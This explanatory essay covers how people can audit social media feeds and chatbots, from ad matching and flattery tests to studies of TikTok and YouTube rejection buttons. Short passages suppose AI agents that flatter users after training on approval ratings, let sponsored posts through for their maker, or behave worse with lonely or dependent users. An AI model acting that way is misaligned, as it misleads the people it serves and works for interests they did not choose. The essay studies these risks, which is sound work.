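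Advertisers also have trouble seeing how the system works. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT matches advertisements to queries that OpenAI's own software writes. Advertisers can't see those queries, and OpenAI has no plans to report which prompts led to their advertisements. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that advertisers can't check what kinds of conversation they are paying to appear in.

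### Asking the same question twice

Chatbots have an advantage for researchers, who can repeat a question as often as they like, changing only one detail, and compare the answers. De Freitas and colleagues did something close to this with the goodbyes they sent to chatbots.

To test for flattery, a researcher could give a chatbot the same essay many times, sometimes as the user's own work and sometimes as a stranger's, and ask for a mark and a list of errors. A higher mark or a shorter list of errors for the user's own work would be flattery, though a gentler tone might only be good manners. The researcher could use the same method for opinions by stating a political view or its opposite before asking a factual question.

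A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so comparing one pair proves very little. Suppose a chatbot recommends a brand in 40 of 100 answers under one condition and 55 of 100 under another. The difference is 15 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 14, so the true effect could be almost zero. With 1,000 answers in each condition, the margin would shrink to about 4 points.

Swapping brand names in otherwise identical questions shows whether the model favours a brand, but the cause may be praise for that brand in the training text. To test sponsorship, researchers have to change who is paying. Comparing free accounts with paid ones is unreliable because the two may use different models. A better method would be to buy advertisements for a real product, switch the campaign on and off on randomly chosen days, and count how often ordinary answers recommend the product. OpenAI opened its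 advertising platform to small businesses in May 2026, so such an experiment needn't be expensive. It could expose a large breach of the promise of independent answers, but a small one might be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

The results also depend on who the tester appears to be. Williams's models behaved well with most users, so an auditor asking sensible questions from a new account would have found nothing wrong. Researchers would need some accounts whose history suggests loneliness, dependence or poor judgement, and should test the app that people use, with its memory switched on. Even then, the responses alone would not show whether they came from a reward for approval or from imitation of human text.

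### Whose agent reads the feed?

An AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as write, could filter a person's feed. It could read a thousand posts, remove the provocation and pass on the twenty worth seeing. What the person sees would then depend less on the platform's formula and more on the agent's objective.

*Agentic AI* draws clues from earlier tools that promised to act for users, including ad blockers. Volunteers maintained the early lists of what to block, and anyone who disagreed with a list could copy and change it. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus began letting "acceptable" advertisements through by default and charging larger advertisers for inclusion. Users could still block most advertising, but the company now earned money from some of the advertisers it let through. A rival, uBlock Origin, refused to take part.

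Google, which sells advertising, later restricted what blocking extensions could do in its Chrome browser. It cited security and speed, and both reasons had some merit, since the older system gave extensions broad powers that malicious ones could abuse. Developers disagree about how much the change weakened blocking. Firefox kept the older system, so people who wanted the stronger blocker could switch browsers.

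AI agents have a similar weak point. Many connect to other services through the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard that Anthropic released in 2024 and later gave to an industry foundation. Platform companies sit on the foundation's governing board, and user organisations have no formal standing there. *Agentic AI* warns that such a board could decide what agents can do for users before users have any say, though its decisions can still be changed. Platforms can also block agents directly, as TikTok did with researchers' automated accounts.

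Even an agent with full access might serve its maker's interests. If the maker sells advertising, it gains when the agent lets sponsored posts through. If the maker trains the agent on thumbs-up ratings, the agent may learn to pick posts that match its user's views, which the user would approve of. Running an open model at home would stop a company from quietly changing the agent later, but the model would keep the tendencies from its original training.

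A user could at least give such an agent instructions that ordinary feeds seldom accept, such as to stop after ten posts. A company that charges a subscription for the agent has little reason to resist that instruction, but one that sells advertising between the posts loses money every time the agent follows it.

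## What can an ordinary user conclude from their own feed?

Ordinary users can't run hundreds of test accounts, as professional auditors do, and have no identical second account for comparison. But they know what they wanted to see, which auditors have to guess. By counting posts for a week or two, they can learn a fair amount about how their feed responds to them, though much less about why the company built it that way.

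A practical method has six steps:

1. Work out who earns money from the feed, and which action brings it in.
2. Read what the platform says about its ranking.
3. Compare the algorithmic feed with the feed of followed accounts.
4. Change one habit at a time and watch the response.
5. Reject an unwanted topic and see whether it goes away.
6. Note which settings are defaults and which are hard to find.

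### Who earns money, and from which action?

Two platforms funded by advertising can benefit from different user behaviour. If advertisers pay for the number of people who see an ad, the platform earns more when people stay longer. X and Facebook more often charge for an action, such as a click or a purchase. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that a company paid this way may care more about getting people to click and interact. If most of the ads in a feed have a button such as "Install" or "Shop now", advertisers are probably paying for actions.

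Users can also ask what a post's author gains. A reviewer may earn a commission when viewers buy through a link, and a campaigner may want signatures. Some authors also pay the platform. The code Twitter published in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Readership didn't necessarily rise by the same factor, because a post's reach also depends on how people respond to it.

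The fact that someone profits from a claim is a reason to check it, but not enough reason to reject it. For example, companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the true claim that smoke alarms save lives.

### How much can an interested adviser tell us?

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something the listener doesn't and wants a slightly different outcome. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the listener can't check it.

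Suppose a blender's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A viewer wants to spend an amount equal to the quality, while a reviewer on commission wants the viewer to spend 0.1 more. The reviewer can't credibly give an exact figure, because a viewer who believed it would be easy to overcharge. A vaguer report can still be honest, such as calling every blender below some quality c "poor" and every other one "good". A viewer who hears "poor" spends the average quality in that range, c/2, and one who hears "good" spends (1 + c)/2.

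The reviewer has no reason to lie if, for a blender exactly at the line, the two amounts are equally far from what the reviewer would like the viewer to spend:

c + 0.1 = (c/2 + (1 + c)/2) / 2

This gives c = 0.3, so "poor" narrows the quality to below 0.3, while "good" narrows it only to between 0.3 and 1. A viewer therefore learns more from criticism of a product than from praise when the reviewer gains from sales.

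For a bias of b, the line falls at 0.5 − 2b. As the bias grows, "good" covers more blenders, and once b reaches 0.25 the viewer learns nothing. A sensible listener therefore discounts an interested adviser's advice by the size of the bias, and ignores it completely only when the bias is large. This is hard to do in practice because the model assumes the listener knows how large the bias is, and people scrolling through a feed rarely do.

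In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people interpret persuasion attempts using what they know about the topic, the persuader and persuasion itself, and that they build up their knowledge of persuasion over a lifetime. Once someone recognises an action as a tactic, its meaning changes, as when a customer notices that a shop assistant compliments everyone.

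Persuasion is harder to recognise in a feed, because an ordinary post has no "Sponsored" label and can persuade people without its author meaning to. Not finding a manipulative author is therefore a poor reason to trust a post.

Labels can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar up close suggested values. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. When the second group had to disclose this incentive, they raised their suggestions by about $4 on average. The estimators discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but not enough to offset the increase, so their guesses were less accurate.

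One explanation is that disclosure made advisers feel free to exaggerate, since they had given fair warning. This could apply to an influencer who writes "#ad" and then praises a product without restraint. It applies less obviously to advertising software, which has no guilt for a disclosure to relieve. Most people adjust too little after reading a disclosure, so it helps to look for a source without the same interest instead of guessing how much to discount the claim.

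### Checking what the platform says

Platforms' lists of ranking factors are most useful for making predictions. If a platform says it considers how long people watch, then skipping a subject for several days should make it appear less often. Users can also check when the platform last updated its list, and whether the list includes a goal or only signals.

These lists won't explain why a particular post appeared. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that even Twitter's published formula couldn't do that, because Twitter did not release the models that make the predictions.

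Several platforms offer a "Why am I seeing this?" button, but its answers can be wrong. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) compared TikTok's explanations with the behaviour of automated accounts. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account, which had never commented on anything. Other reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, appeared in every explanation, so users couldn't learn from them how their own behaviour had affected the choice.

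Explanations of advertisements can also be incomplete. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) examined Facebook ads that were clearly local or about a specific interest. Most explanations for the local ads didn't mention location, and most for the ads about specific interests gave only generic reasons. The researchers suspect this is because advertisers increasingly let Facebook's software choose the audience. If so, an explanation can accurately describe what the advertiser asked for and still omit why the software picked this person.

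A user can test a platform's explanation for a recommendation by checking the stated reasons against their own history. If the explanation cites their comments but they never comment, that reason is false, and they should trust the other reasons less. Their history can't contradict a reason like "Popular in your country", so it deserves little weight.

Knowing more about algorithms may not make people better at spotting bad explanations. *Understanding the “Why”* (Alam, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 120 people in which those with more algorithmic literacy rated platforms' explanations more favourably. That gap was larger than any difference between platforms. But a favourable rating doesn't show that an explanation is true, and the TikTok audit gives reason to worry about people who find such explanations satisfying. The experiment didn't teach participants about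 algorithms, so it can't show what a course in algorithmic literacy would do.

### Counting posts

If a service offers both an algorithmic feed and a following feed, a user can open both on the same day and sort the posts in each by one question chosen beforehand, such as "Does this post attack someone?" A reliable comparison takes more posts than most people expect. Suppose 12 of the first 50 posts in the algorithmic feed are attacks, compared with 6 of 50 in the following feed. The difference is 12 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 15, so the difference could be due to chance. With 48 of 200 against 24 of 200, the margin falls to about 7 points, and the difference is probably real.

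The user can also record, for each post, whether they want to see more like it. If the algorithmic feed has more attacks and the user wanted fewer, that is better evidence than the count alone that the feed poorly matches what they want.

One day's feed is a bad sample. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) used software to sort 2.65 million videos from 100 people's TikTok histories into 100 groups by content. On a given day, people spent about half their viewing time on five groups, but on average four of those five were different the next day. Over six months, a person's top five groups took up about a fifth of their viewing time. Someone who judged TikTok by a single evening could easily mistake a passing run of videos for a lasting preference of the company's or their own.

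### Changing one habit at a time

A user can test whether a habit affects their feed by changing it for several days, changing it back, and then repeating the process. For example, someone could watch cooking videos to the end as usual for three days, skip them for three days, and then start watching again. If cooking videos become rarer after the skipping starts and more common after the watching resumes, the habit is a likely cause. A single drop is much weaker evidence, because the season or the news could also have caused it.

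Many people expect their feed to respond to their actions too soon. TikTok users, for example, commonly believe that liking a video changes the next few videos. Masood's team tested this with about 83,000 likes, using a measure of distance between videos. On this measure, two gaming clips were 28 apart, and a gaming clip and a concert were about 58 apart. The ten videos after a like were on average 4.6 further from the liked video than the ten before it. The next 50 and the next 100 were also slightly further away.

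This is good evidence against a sudden, visible shift towards the liked video, but it doesn't show that likes do nothing. People may be most likely to press the button in the middle of a run of similar videos that would have ended anyway. To measure a like's effect, we would need to know which videos TikTok would have shown without it, and the histories don't contain those.

People act on their theories about how a recommendation system works, whether or not those theories are true. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. They told some participants that the software would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. Everyone's songs were chosen at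 random, so only the participants' beliefs could explain the difference.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they do similar things on real platforms. Some avoid reacting to things they like so they won't be shown too much of them. Others browse in private windows or keep separate accounts for different moods.

The experiment shows that one sentence about how a system works can immediately change what people do. It doesn't show that their recommendations improve, and a false sentence would presumably change behaviour just as easily. The result also means that users who are already training their feed should write down what they are doing before testing anything else. Otherwise they may mistake the feed's response to their own tactics for how it treats everyone.

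### Does "Not interested" work?

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested several ways to remove a topic from YouTube's recommendations. In August 2022, each of 139 automated accounts watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics and then repeated one action 40 times. The researchers also surveyed American adults about the buttons. The ratings in the last column come from respondents who had used that button to remove unwanted videos.

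| Action | Change in the topic's share of the homepage | Adults who knew the button | Users' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | −88% | 56% | 3.4 |
| Delete a video from the history | −77% | 51% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Dislike a video already watched | −45% | 94% | 2.5 |
| Watch neutral news instead | −38% | – | – |
| Only refresh the page | +32% | – | – |

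Users rated "Don't recommend channel" highest, although it did much less than "Not interested" to remove the topic. This is probably because its success is easier to see. The rejected channels almost never came back, but other channels on the same subject replaced them. The higher rating may be fair for someone who objects to a particular channel. Liu and colleagues also report that this button was the most effective of those compared in an earlier Mozilla test with real users.

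None of the actions significantly reduced the topic in the recommendations beside a video. A user who tested the button only there might conclude it was fake, while one who looked only at the homepage would think it worked very well. Tests also need a comparison, because the topic's share rose even when the accounts did nothing, as the last row shows.

TikTok's "Not interested" button also changes the feed. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied one account's viewing history to several new accounts in the phone app, then made each copy behave differently. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them and 16% for accounts that skipped them. The share was 4.75% for accounts that watched each one and then marked it "Not interested", about the same as for accounts with no history of watching cooking videos.

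The researchers then tested what happens when an account stops rejecting a topic and starts watching it again. In 11 of 15 runs, the topic became clearly more common on accounts that had previously only skipped it than on accounts that kept skipping. For accounts that had used the button, this happened in 5 of 15 runs. Northeastern University said the results show that rejected topics may reappear within minutes after a user stops pressing the button. But these accounts had also gone back to watching the videos in full, so the experiment shows that new viewing can override an old rejection, not that a rejection wears off by itself.

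A user can therefore run a fair test at home. They pick one topic and count how often it appears in 200 videos. For several days, they press the button to reject every video on that topic and watch none of them. They then count again, stop pressing the button, and keep skipping the topic. If it comes back, their viewing is less likely to be the reason.

### Defaults and hidden buttons

On TikTok, users can reach the "Not interested" button only by pressing and holding on a video or opening the "Share" menu, which is an odd place for it. Few people will use a control that is hard to find, even if it works well. On Kuaishou, a large Chinese video app, about 29% of users gave negative feedback on at least one video in a month of 2022, according to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025). The rest may have been satisfied, unaware of the buttons or unwilling to bother.

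Users can count the taps needed to like a video and to reject one, and check whether the app remembers their choice of feed after they close it. These details are some evidence of a company's priorities, because companies choose their defaults and can measure how many people change them. The evidence is not strong, since a small screen has room for only a few buttons and designers have an innocent reason to show the most popular ones. A control that disappears, or a setting that keeps reverting to the company's preferred choice, is harder to explain this way.

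### Weighing a clue

Suppose a user thinks a feed is equally likely to be tuned for time spent or for satisfaction. They reject a topic many times, and it keeps coming back. The strength of this clue depends on how likely it would be under each explanation. Say the chance is 60% if the feed is tuned for time spent and 20% if it is tuned for satisfaction. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

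Imagine 100 such feeds, 50 of each kind. The topic would persist in 30 of the feeds tuned for time and in 10 of those tuned for satisfaction. Of the 40 feeds where it persists, 30 are tuned for time:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

The clue raises the probability of the first explanation from 50% to 75%. Someone who started at 20% would only reach about 43%, so two reasonable people can see the same feed and still disagree.

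A clue that is equally likely under both explanations doesn't change the user's estimate. If the user kept watching the topic while rejecting it, the topic might have a 60% chance of persisting either way. The calculation then gives 0.30 / 0.60, or the 50% the user started with. Many things people notice about feeds are equally uninformative. Accurate personalisation, for instance, is expected both from a company that wants to hold people's attention and from one that wants to please them.

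A second topic that persists would raise the probability from 75% to 90% if it were independent of the first. If both persist because the button is broken, the second adds almost no evidence. The calculation also assumes that one of the two explanations is right, but a feed tuned mainly for replies, as X's appears to be, fits neither.

### How good are people's theories?

Researchers call users' informal explanations of algorithms folk theories. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested how well 1,250 Americans could form them. Each person saw political posts ranked by one of 25 rules, then practised predicting which of two new posts would rank higher, with feedback after each try. They then made more predictions without feedback.

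Five of the rules, including newest first, most likes and most toxic, were easy to notice, used a single idea and matched what people meant by that idea. People predicted these correctly 85% of the time. For the other twenty, which included combinations of signals and rules with random noise, they were correct 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Overall, 11% of participants described a rule that fully or largely matched the real one.

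When likes, replies and similar counts played no part in the ranking, 44% of people still thought they did. Anyone who has read about engagement ranking is probably prone to the same mistake.

A theory could also predict the ranking well and still be wrong. One participant predicted that the shorter post would rank first and was correct 87% of the time, though the actual rule was based on likes, reposts and views. Among the posts in the study, ranking by likes gave the same order as ranking by replies, reposts or views in every pair the researchers compared, so a person who saw popular posts at the top couldn't tell which count was responsible.

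More than 50 participants responded to wrong predictions by adding factors to their theory, often without saying how they fitted together. Such a theory is hard to disprove, because some combination of factors will fit almost any feed. A better approach is to write down a prediction that could fail, such as "If I skip fitness videos for four days, my feed will show half as many", and to drop the theory if the prediction fails.

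The experiment may have been easier than interpreting a real feed because its rules were the same for everyone and never changed, but participants had only about 20 minutes instead of months, which may have made it harder.

### Intentions, other people and habits

Automated accounts that showed an interest in sports betting soon got a TikTok feed in which 44.5% of videos were about betting, compared with 1.5% on an account that skipped everything, according to Kaplan and colleagues. Accounts interested in cooking got exactly the same share of cooking videos. A system that gives people more of whatever they watch explains both results, so a user whose feed fills with betting videos can't conclude from that alone that TikTok is trying to turn them into a gambler.

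The same study shows why one feed is a poor guide to others. The researchers ran the same comparison of skipping and the "Not interested" button 15 times. The button worked clearly better in ten runs and no better in five, so two careful people could follow the same steps and get different results. Platforms also differ, and few users can check their findings against research on their own app. Mosnar and colleagues noted that, as of 2025, most audits had covered search engines or YouTube and none had covered Instagram.

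Users can also mistake their own habits for the platform's aim. The young adults in the news-feed study by Kim and colleagues often engaged with low-quality posts and blamed algorithms that put engagement first. But such choices shape what feeds show, and even a company that wanted to please these users would have had trouble deciding whether to go by their clicks or their stated wishes.

A topic can appear even without any such habit, because feeds predict someone's reaction partly from how similar users reacted to similar posts, as Brown explains. A new parent may get videos about divorce because other new parents watched them, so the videos are weak evidence about the viewer's marriage or the company's plans.

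Records help separate these causes. TikTok lets people download their viewing history, usually for about the last six months, with the time each video started. If one video started at 12:12:12 and the next at 12:12:24, the person spent at most 12 seconds on the first. A user who suspects that TikTok keeps forcing a subject on them can check roughly how long they watched it the last twenty times it appeared.
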